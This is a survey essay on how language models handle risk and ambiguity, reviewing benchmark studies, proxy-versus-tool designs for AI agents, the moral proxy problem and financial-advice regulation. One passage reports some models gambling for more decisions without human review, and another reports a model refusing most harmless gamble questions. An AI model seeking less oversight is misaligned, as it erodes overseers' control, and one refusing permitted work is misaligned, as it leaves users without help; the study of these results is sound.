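Anyone who maximises expected value obeys the axioms, but so does the saver with square-root utility who keeps her $11,000, even though her choice doesn't maximise expected value. Someone can also give steady answers that violate the axioms. For example, a person who chose A and D in every version of the Allais problem would break independence each time.

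*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes between scoring a model's choices against correct answers and checking whether the choices are consistent with each other. Most choices between gambles have no correct answer. Some researchers treat the option with the highest expected value as correct anyway, so a model that is cautious but perfectly consistent gets a low score.

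### Models from 2022 to 2024

In early tests, GPT models violated the independence axiom in the Allais problem, but in the opposite direction from most people. GPT-4 gave consistent answers to the Allais problem but failed the Ellsberg problem until researchers gave it normative principles to follow.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models from this period sixteen classic questions and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. They labelled an answer "rational" if it fitted expected utility and correct reasoning about probability, "human-like" if it was the irrational answer that most people give, and "other" otherwise. The table shows how the largest model from each of four companies did on four questions about risk and ambiguity. Each cell gives the percentage of rational answers, then the percentage of human-like ones.

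| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcomes framed as gains or losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Loss aversion | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Probability weighting | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

The framing question is a choice between a sure $500 and a coin flip for $1,000. Three of the four models took the sure amount every time when the amounts were gains and the coin flip every time when they were losses.

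Ten of the other questions were about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample, and had correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Newer and larger models did better on these questions, but they gave fewer rational answers to the questions about preferences and came no closer to expected utility.

The labels make the models look somewhat less consistent than they were. On the framing question, Bini and colleagues count only the cautious pair of answers as rational. A model that chose the coin flip both times would also be consistent with expected utility theory, since the final outcomes are the same in both versions, but its answers would be classified as "other".

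### Answers in a single token

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the axioms more directly. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, given each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns spread. The models had to answer with one token, the unit of text a model produces at a single step, so they could not reason first. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each answer from the model's internal scores. For the private models, they estimated it, usually by asking the same question many times.

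All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse in both respects. Eleven models also had transitive preferences in at least 95% of the cases that could reveal a cycle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 86%.

The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. A model without a bias would pick A half the time, but Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always picked the same label. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the user gets the same portfolio either way, but the bias can also decide the choice between portfolios that are almost equally good. To remove the bias, Buchanan and Foster asked most questions in both orders and averaged the results before testing transitivity. A user who asks only once may get a less consistent answer.

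Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect how a model chooses between the original two. If it changes the odds between them by a factor of k, the model scores

2 / (1 + k)

so a perfect score is 1. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A model would score 0.12 if the useless portfolio changed the odds about fifteenfold. This test is stricter than the rule about irrelevant alternatives that Nielsen and Rehbeck put to people, because a model can fail it without changing its favourite. It is also a different test from independence, which concerns gambles that share a part. None of these portfolio questions could have revealed the Allais pattern.

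To measure risk attitudes, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β is zero for a risk-neutral model and positive for a risk-averse one. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 for the Qwen 3 models and 0.011 for Ministral 3. To see what that difference means, take one portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 35%. The second is better if β is below 5/1,200, or about 0.004. By these estimates the Qwen 3 models would take the second portfolio, while Ministral 3 and GPT-4o (0.007) would take the first. So a user who does not say how much risk she wants may get a different portfolio depending on whose model she asks.

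### Reasoning and conversational models

Models that reason before answering behave differently. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, how they described the odds, and whether they asked for an explanation. For each version, they recorded how often a model chose a given gamble, then correlated these rates with the choices of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff.

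The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to solve mathematical problems step by step, behaved much like the imaginary agent. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations with the agent between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5, and people had a correlation of 0.14. Conversational models did not closely match people's choices either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most similar to people, with a correlation of 0.42 with their choices.

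Ge and colleagues suggest that people scored so low because the gambles were the kind on which people tend to depart from the theory. With only three pairs, a different selection could easily change the exact figures. A low score also doesn't prove that anyone was irrational, since a consistent but cautious person would score below 1.

The effects of order and framing are better evidence of inconsistency, because neither should change a person's choices, however cautious or bold that person is. Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers whichever gamble came first and whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to both, and framing affected them more than it affected the 360 people. Part of that difference may come from the method, because Ge and colleagues treated all the people as a single chooser, so two people who switched in opposite directions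 would cancel out. Even so, a conversational model would be a poor tool for catching framing effects in people's choices.

The reasoning models were less reliable when they had to work out the odds from past payoffs. Ge and colleagues sometimes replaced a description such as "70% chance of $100, 30% chance of $0" with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from the gamble. All the leading models then moved away from maximising expected payoff, while people moved closer to it. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved more, and the conversational models and most of the reasoning models with public weights moved a long way. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the list was probably not the problem. This weakness matters for advice because evidence about real risks often comes as a record of outcomes, such as a fund's past returns.

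### The drift toward risk neutrality

The most detailed measurements come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. (The tokens were imaginary points, not units of text.) They offered each model each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and fitted a curve to how often it chose the sure amount. They took the sure amount at which the curve crossed 50% as the model's certainty equivalent.

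A risk-neutral chooser's certainty equivalent for this gamble is 10 tokens. But the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat 9.5 as risk neutral.

They tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. In the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens at the start, with GPT-4.1. It had reached 9.29 by GPT-5.1 and 9.49 by GPT-5.6. It changed less steadily in the smaller models, falling from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4 in the smallest size and jumping from 7.23 to 10.02 in a single generation in the middle size. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

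The newer models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues asked four leading models the same question in many versions, some reworded in styles from legalese to a drill sergeant's orders and others with added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday." The table shows how much each model's certainty equivalent varied, in tokens. The first row gives the standard deviation over repeats of the same question, and the other rows give the largest gap between versions. The figures for the two kinds of rewriting exclude the 20% of versions that varied most.

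| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same question repeated) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Sentence added | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

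Larger numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four. One sentence in the paper calls it the most stable, but that contradicts the definition of the measures and the appendix.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models became steadier because they now calculate the expected value and act on it. A calculation gives the same result however someone words the question. As evidence, they found that early GPT models were closer to risk neutral when they were given all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

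Some cautious answers were also stable. When a bad outcome would trigger a definite disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, models avoided the gamble under every rewording. Their switching point moved by at most 6% of the range of possible payoffs, compared with 15% to 24% when the bad outcome was just a lower number. So a model that gives stable answers may be applying a fixed rule other than maximising expected value.

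### Larger stakes, other people and realistic cases

The same models were no longer risk neutral when the gambles were in dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues offered them gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, with expected values from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the share of the expected value each model would give up to avoid the gamble. The last row gives the same share for the saver with $11,000 and square-root utility.

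| Chooser | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| The saver | less than 0.01% | about 7% |

Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The prompt stated the expected value of each gamble, so a failure to calculate it can't explain the larger models' caution.

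Caution that grows with the stakes is consistent with the axioms. A person with a normal amount of money has almost no reason to fear a $10 gamble and good reason to fear a $10 million one. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures are close to the saver's. The caution of the Claude and Gemini models at $10 is harder to explain. Opus 5 would pay about 50 cents to avoid a gamble between $5 and $15, while the saver would pay less than a tenth of a cent. Rabin's theorem implies that no sensible utility function for total wealth produces that much caution over so little money.

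A model's attitude to risk can look different from one test to the next. Sonnet 5 was risk neutral when it chose between tokens for itself, but the most cautious of these models when it chose between sums of money. Someone who tests a model on a small account before trusting it with her pension may find it becomes more cautious than she expected.

Mikaelson and colleagues next varied who would receive the tokens, telling nine models to choose for themselves, for another AI system, or for a person whose preferences they had to estimate. Five models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for the person as for any other recipient. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. For Opus 5 the figures were 9.10 and 7.98. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B, did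 not reliably distinguish between recipients. They stayed close to risk neutral even when asked to estimate what a person would want, which may or may not suit that person.

Attaching a consequence to the tokens usually made models more cautious. In some versions, each token was worth $10 to a person. In others, more tokens gave an AI system more computing power or steered its behaviour more strongly toward helpfulness. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were toward the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of these consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues do not claim that the models took the promises as real.

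They also wrote thirteen realistic cases, on subjects from crops to medicine to an AI system's own resources. Most models stayed close to risk neutral in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six. In one case, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between an investment with a steady return and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year for ten years. With a steady return of 6%, $100 grows to $179. The riskier investment turns it into $311 or $122, an average of $216. Opus 5 did this calculation and still chose the steady investment. It wrote that the pension fund owes fixed pensions, that a shortfall would hurt teachers who never agreed to the risk, and that a surplus would help them less than a shortfall would harm them.

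That answer fits expected utility theory, because the steady fund can have the higher expected utility if money needed to pay the pensions is worth more than any surplus. Opus 5's answer took into account how much each outcome was worth, whereas the chatbot's advice to the saver to buy the share did not. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse in the pension case, but in few other cases.

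In another case, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, writing that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash took the gamble even when the sure option was 34 decisions, because the average of 80 and 10 is 45. That average is correct, but it justifies the gamble only if more independence is better. The models' choices clearly differ, but their written reasons may not be the real cause, as Mikaelson and colleagues warn.

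Mikaelson and colleagues could not measure the attitude of Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, because it refused to answer so many questions. It refused every time it had to choose tokens for itself, and 69% of the time when it chose for a person. In the case about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. A refusal is not a choice of the sure amount, so the refusals don't show that Opus 5.5 is extremely risk averse, as the paper describes it. The order effect suggests that something in the wording triggered them.

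All these gambles offered even odds, so they can't show whether a model overweights a 1% chance or prefers certainty to a 99% chance. The Allais pattern depends on such preferences. The drift toward expected value makes that pattern less likely, since a model that always maximised expected value would choose B and D, but these experiments don't establish that the newest models obey independence.

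### Unlimited prizes and unknown odds

A model can give a human-like answer without choosing as a person does. In the St. Petersburg game, it might give a low price because it is cautious about large gambles, or because its training text includes many statements that people pay little to play. Huang and colleagues change the game's structure to test whether models evaluate risk coherently or only produce human-like numbers. Someone with square-root utility and no other money would pay half as much if every prize were halved. A model that only repeated a familiar answer might not halve its price.

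There is less evidence on ambiguity than on risk, and it is older. Bini and colleagues used a version of the Ellsberg problem with two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with known odds, whichever colour wins. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B did the same in 100 out of 100 answers. No assignment of probabilities is consistent with preferring that urn for both colours, but a dislike of unknown odds is poor evidence of a mistake. The models may also have recognised the problem and repeated its well-known answer.

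Ge and colleagues came closest to testing reasoning models under ambiguity when they gave them lists of past payoffs. If a gamble paid out in 15 of 20 trials, the true chance could plausibly be anything from about 53% to 89%. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still chose much as an expected payoff maximiser would, which suggests that they treated the observed frequency as the probability. However, Ge and colleagues did not offer them a choice between known and unknown odds, so we can't tell from the experiment whether these models would accept a lower expected payoff to avoid ambiguity.

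### Training and prompts

Training for mathematical reasoning is the best-supported explanation for the move toward expected value. Ge and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of the same open models. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, chose almost at random between losses, while the mathematical version almost always took the same option. The mathematical version's choices also came much closer to maximising expected payoff. Larger Qwen models showed a similar pattern, as did the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training.

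Training seems to have changed how much weight models give to expected value more than their ability to calculate it. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other models classify 13,538 answers in which a model had not chosen the option with the higher expected value. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and rarely got it wrong. Older models more often gave the details of the case more weight than the expected values. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, it ignored those details in 35% of its answers, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6.

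Newer models were closer to maximising expected value in six of the seven families. The exception was GLM, whose newer model was more cautious than its predecessor. Bini and colleagues found instead that preferences became more human-like as models advanced. The age of their models helps to explain the difference, because the newest date from 2024, before training for mathematical reasoning became widespread.

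Safety training may push models toward caution, but the evidence for this is weaker. Bini and colleagues suspect that models became more human-like because developers trained them on people's ratings of their answers. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect from a similar stage of training in the open models, which counts against that explanation. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that safety training could explain why models grow more cautious as the stakes rise, but note that the models may instead be copying people, who do the same. Opus 5's remarks about oversight sound like a product of safety training, yet Sonnet 5, from the same company, was hardly affected by the details of the cases. Settling the question would require testing the same leading model before and after its safety training.

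Prompts have had smaller and less predictable effects. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers to the preference questions rose by 4.3 percentage points. Telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 3.9 points. On the three prospect theory questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes they describe, cut the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

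Asking models to explain their choices also had mixed effects. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, most models came closer to maximising expected payoff when they had to give a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation instead often undid part of the gain. Ge and colleagues think that models without mathematical training may write more when asked for mathematics without reasoning any better.

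Further training changes a model's attitude to risk more reliably. Buchanan and Foster started with Llama 3.1 8B, which had a β of about 0.009. They trained one copy toward a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and another toward 0.0045. Both copies then chose between portfolios largely in line with their targets. A developer can therefore train a model to have a particular attitude to risk, but has to decide which one.

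## Whose attitude to risk a model should apply

A model that always maximises expected value never contradicts itself, but it can still give bad advice. Suppose a woman has $50,000 and can take an even chance of gaining $40,000 or losing $30,000. She would end up with either $90,000 or $20,000, which is $55,000 on average, so a risk-neutral model tells her to accept. But suppose her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, so that doubling her money is worth the same to her however much she has. Keeping her money then gives her

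ln 50,000 ≈ 10.82

while the gamble gives her

½ ln 90,000 + ½ ln 20,000 ≈ 10.66.

Her certainty equivalent for the gamble is √(90,000 × 20,000), or about $42,400. For her, taking the model's advice is as bad as giving away $7,600. Like the saver's chatbot, the model maximised dollars instead of what she values.

If she had $500,000 and the same utility function, her certainty equivalent would be about $503,800 and she should accept. So a model needs information about her wealth as well as her attitude to risk. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* notes that models acting for users have to infer the users' preferences from prompts, past behaviour and demographic information. Where that information is incomplete, the model's own attitude to risk takes the place of the user's, and *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some models have stable risk attitudes.

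### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two designs for AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. A proxy represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool fixes or tightly limits its attitude to risk, and the user decides whether to accept it, usually by choosing from a menu. A good proxy for the woman with $50,000 would turn the gamble down. A menu might offer her one tool that would take it and another that wouldn't.

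They model the tool on the choice of funds in an American retirement plan. They reproduce a menu from the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | What $10,000 became | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

An investor can see from this roughly how much return she would have given up by being cautious and how much loss she would have avoided. The experts who drew up the menu also limited her options, since no portfolio on it is all stocks or all bonds.

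The case for a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser puts a cautious client's retirement savings into a very risky investment without telling her, and it pays off. She has lost nothing if her caution was only a way to get money. But if she also cares about not being exposed to such risks, he has deprived her of that, even though she is richer.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma argues that this distinction matters more than any general theory of why we should respect other people's wishes. Her example is a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18, an average loss of 1.8 years. If the patient values safety in itself, the usual reasons for respecting her wishes also apply to her caution. If she only wants a long life, a doctor who takes the chance for her is pursuing her goal in a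 way she wouldn't have chosen, and it is less clear that he has done anything wrong. A cautious person might even prefer someone bolder to act for her. The same person may have both kinds of caution, and they would be hard to tell apart in practice.

A proxy makes the most sense when other people will treat its choices as the user's own. An assistant that writes a user's emails and arranges her meetings misrepresents her if it takes risks she would never take.

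The main practical argument for tools is that attitudes to risk are hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite evidence that different methods don't even identify the same people as the most cautious. A person's attitude can also vary from one part of life to another, so someone who arrives at the airport at the last minute may be very careful with her pension. A developer can train a model to match a person's survey answers, as *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes, but the model can't capture that person's attitude more accurately than the answers do.

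Copying a person's choices one by one can also defeat her larger aims. Someone who picks the safe option for every investment will probably retire with much less money, which may be what she feared most. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that the case for tools is stronger overall. Their argument is convincing for investment funds and flight bookings, where a developer can publish a track record. It is weaker for a single large gamble like the one above, because a menu helps only a user who already knows which attitude suits her.

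Some users have attitudes to risk that no developer should copy. An investor might want an agent to put all his savings into lottery tickets. A human adviser couldn't stop him, but wouldn't have to help. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a compromise in which a proxy copies its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. Someone then has to decide what is unreasonable, which reopens the dispute about paternalism.

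The case for limiting how far a proxy copies a person's attitude to risk is much stronger when other people bear the risk. Suppose a passenger is extremely averse to being late. The surest way for her driverless car to arrive on time may be to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, so a car that faithfully copied her caution would endanger everyone else on the road. Her dislike of lateness gives her no authority over the risks that pedestrians face, so a proxy should copy her attitude only toward risks that are hers to take.

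### The moral proxy problem

The car could also be acting for someone other than its passenger, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, who decides how thousands of cars will drive. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right attitude to risk depends on whom such a system acts for, a question she calls the moral proxy problem.

Suppose an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral system always chooses the second accident, because going there saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue after reflection, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. If every life counts equally, diminishing returns can't explain their choice,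 so it reflects the kind of caution Buchak's theory allows. A human coordinator might face such a decision once in a career. If the system stands in for that coordinator, it should be able to make the cautious choice.

A designer's decision is different because the chosen rule will apply to every such emergency. Over 100 independent emergencies, always taking the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100. Seen this way, the cautious rule looks unreasonable, and the designer should make the system risk neutral.

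Neither person is inconsistent, because the coordinator faces one emergency at a time and the designer faces all hundred together. But the system has to go to one accident or the other, so it can't follow both people. Negotiation doesn't avoid the problem, since they would first have to agree whether they were negotiating about one emergency or a hundred.

Thoma's other example has the same structure. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling beside the road, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such incidents, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200.

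If cars apply their drivers' attitudes to risk, more people will almost certainly die. If they apply their designers' attitudes, companies and governments take over decisions that individuals used to make, and those individuals may have to live with results they would not have chosen. Either choice also makes responsibility harder to assign. It seems unfair to blame a designer for the total number of deaths when the cars only copied their drivers, or to blame a driver for a gamble she would have refused.

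For some problems, everyone can agree on a common setting. If all cars coordinate, for example, there are fewer traffic jams and every driver benefits. Thoma points out that risk neutrality is different, because it changes the choice made in each incident but not the odds. A cautious driver therefore has no reason of her own to accept it.

The people at risk may have a reason to want a risk-neutral model. A resident who doesn't know which accident she might be in is more likely to survive if the rescue centre gambles, so she should want the riskier rule however cautious she is. The case for neutrality is therefore strong in emergency services. It is weaker in financial advice, where the person who may lose the money is the one who would have refused the gamble.

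Suppose 1,000 people with $50,000 each take the original gamble on a model's advice, and their outcomes are independent. Their average wealth will be near $55,000, but about half of them will have only $20,000. If they all have logarithmic utility, their total utility falls, so even a designer who adds up everyone's utility should tell them to refuse. Thoma's argument supports risk neutrality about what people value, so applying it directly to dollars is a mistake.

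A conflict remains if these people value every dollar equally but give a probability p of a better outcome a weight of only p², as the saver might. Each of them values the gamble at $20,000 + ¼ × $70,000 = $37,500 and would refuse it. The designer is right that accepting adds about $5 million to their total wealth, but none of them will receive the average unless they agree to pool their winnings.

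### Repeated and correlated gambles

The designer's argument relies on luck evening out over many gambles, which happens reliably only if the gambles are independent. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of repeating a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, with an expected gain of $125 each time.

Now suppose all the bets depend on the same market. In a good year each bet has a 70% chance of winning, and in a bad year it has a 30% chance. Good and bad years are equally likely, so each bet on its own still has a 50% chance of winning.

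| Number of bets | Expected gain | Chance of an overall loss, independent bets | Chance of an overall loss, shared market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | $1,250 | 38% | 45% |
| 100 | $12,500 | 7% | 50% |
| 1,000 | $125,000 | about 0.0003% | 50% |

When all the bets depend on the same market, making more of them evens out the luck of each bet but not the effect of a bad year. In a bad year the average bet loses $225, so someone who makes 1,000 of them is almost certain to lose a lot of money. Making many bets would protect her only if they were still favourable in a bad year, which here means winning more than 43% of the time.

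Thoma acknowledges that her examples assume independence. That assumption is doubtful for a model that advises millions of people. If it recommends the same shares to all of them, they will lose money together if those shares fall. If it overestimates the chance that a certain kind of business succeeds, it makes the same error for everyone who asks. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often correlated, and cite the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs. A developer may have reason to be more cautious than any single user, because it could harm all of them at once.

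Repetition can also fail when the outcomes are independent, if the stakes are large compared with a person's wealth. The gamble on $50,000 multiplies the woman's money by either 1.8 or 0.4, so one win and one loss leave her with $36,000. If she staked the same proportion ten times, her expected wealth would be about $130,000, but five wins and five losses would leave her with about $9,700, and she would have an 83% chance of ending up with less than she started with. Being risk neutral because things even out is sound advice for many small, separate risks, such as the appliance insurance that Rabin's argument applies to, but not for a few large ones.

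### When the user's attitude is unknown

A model often has no good evidence of how the user feels about risk. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude until one knows better. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. She would need everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but not to stop and fix the belts, even if that made them late.

Buchak (2026) connects this kind of choice with dividing benefits and burdens among several people. On this view, a person's possible futures are a little like the members of a group, and the ones that would go worst have the strongest claim to protection. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* raises the difficulty that this argument seems to justify caution even on behalf of someone known to like risk.

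Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the cautious default counts the harm of exposing someone to a loss but not the harm of depriving her of a gain. A client whose adviser was too timid can fairly complain that she missed a chance at money she wanted. Assuming that losses matter more is already risk averse. This is hard to see in the seatbelt example because a crash is so much worse than being late.

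A better way to choose a default would be to compare how much each error costs and how many people it affects. Suppose a model has to give everyone with $50,000 the same advice about the original gamble, and some of them are risk neutral while the others have logarithmic utility. Telling a risk-neutral person to refuse costs her $5,000, while telling someone with logarithmic utility to accept costs her the equivalent of about $7,600. If the groups are the same size, the model should advise everyone to refuse. If more than about 60% are risk neutral, it should advise everyone to accept, at least if a dollar's worth of harm counts the same for each person.

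A model could instead apply the population's average attitude to risk, which the philosopher Tobey Scharding has proposed as the test of whether a public risk is justified. That makes sense for a project such as a dam, since everyone downstream has to live with the same decision. A chatbot can give each person different advice, so there is less reason for it to use the average.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis, Zhou (2026) makes the default attitude to risk depend on how often a decision is made and how many people it affects. For rare decisions that affect few people, the decision-maker may use any reasonable attitude. For rare decisions that affect many, she must avoid risk, and for frequent decisions she must maximise expected utility. This fits the argument for risk neutrality over many independent gambles, but frequent decisions that all depend on the same market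 aren't independent and should be treated more like one large decision.

How people choose for each other offers little guidance. A meta-analysis that Thoma cites found that people's choices for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. People were more cautious for others than for themselves in some settings and bolder in other settings.

A chatbot can usually ask the user about her attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with one question, how willing she is to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10, and using the answer to assign her to a broad category. An agent that books international flights might have users arrive at the airport four hours early if they answer 2 and two hours early if they answer 8. It can then adjust to each user's feedback, but only for travel, because what it learns there may not apply to her investments.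 They also suggest that after a bad result the agent should tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether she still wants it to take such chances.

This is a sensible way to choose an airport arrival time, but a score of 6 isn't enough to decide whether someone should risk $30,000 of her $50,000. For a decision that large, the model should ask her about the decision itself, such as what she would have to give up if she were left with $20,000 and what she would do with $90,000. A default is best kept for small decisions and cases where nobody can answer in time.

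### What the law asks of financial advisers

Financial regulators faced this problem before chatbots existed. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm must ask a client about her knowledge and experience, her ability to bear losses, and her objectives, including her tolerance for risk, before giving her investment advice (European Commission, 2020). Ability and tolerance are separate requirements, and a 0-to-10 question covers only tolerance. The woman with $50,000 might describe herself as adventurous and still be unable to pay her rent after losing $30,000.

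The investment firm is responsible for the suitability assessment even when an automated system provides all of the advice, under the version of the detailed rule that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU (Better Regulation, *Article 54 Assessment of suitability and suitability reports*). The *MiFID II supervisory briefing on suitability* (2019), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, applies the same supervision to systems that clients use directly and to those that human advisers use behind the scenes.

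The EU is changing some of these requirements. Under a political agreement from December 2025, advisers will no longer have to assess a client's knowledge and experience when they recommend diversified, simple and cheap products, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Political Agreement on the EU Retail Investment Strategy*. They will still have to match the product to the client's financial situation, needs and objectives. The Council of the EU endorsed the final text in June 2026, according to Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), but the European Parliament still has to confirm it. The law firm Linklaters expects most of the changes to apply from about the second quarter of 2029.

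In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, requires brokers to base recommendations to retail customers on a profile that includes risk tolerance. American rules on workplace pensions are closer to the off-the-shelf design. Clatterbuck and colleagues explain that plan operators must help workers compare funds by showing each fund's returns over one, five and ten years beside a suitable market index. They propose similar records for AI agents. For example, an AI travel agent with a given attitude to risk could come with figures for how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports.

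The European rules and Regulation Best Interest both require advice to suit the particular client. A firm can't defend a recommendation that was too risky for one client by showing that its clients gained on average. In Thoma's terms, the adviser acts for the individual. However, these duties apply to regulated firms and may not cover a general-purpose chatbot, even when people ask it the same questions. The chatbot's developer could still adopt the same practice by having the model ask what the user can afford to lose before it recommends a gamble.

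## How people respond to machine recommendations under risk and ambiguity

A model's attitude to risk matters only if people act on its advice. If a chatbot recommends that the saver with $11,000 buy the business share, she can buy it, keep her money, or offer her relative $4,000 for a smaller share. Research on how people respond to machine advice began with forecasts, which turn out right or wrong. Advice about gambles is harder to study because the best choice also depends on how much risk a person wants.

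### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human forecaster over a better algorithm. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In one of their five experiments, 361 people used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model outperformed people in all five experiments, but those who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a human. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also include a softer form, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which is better.

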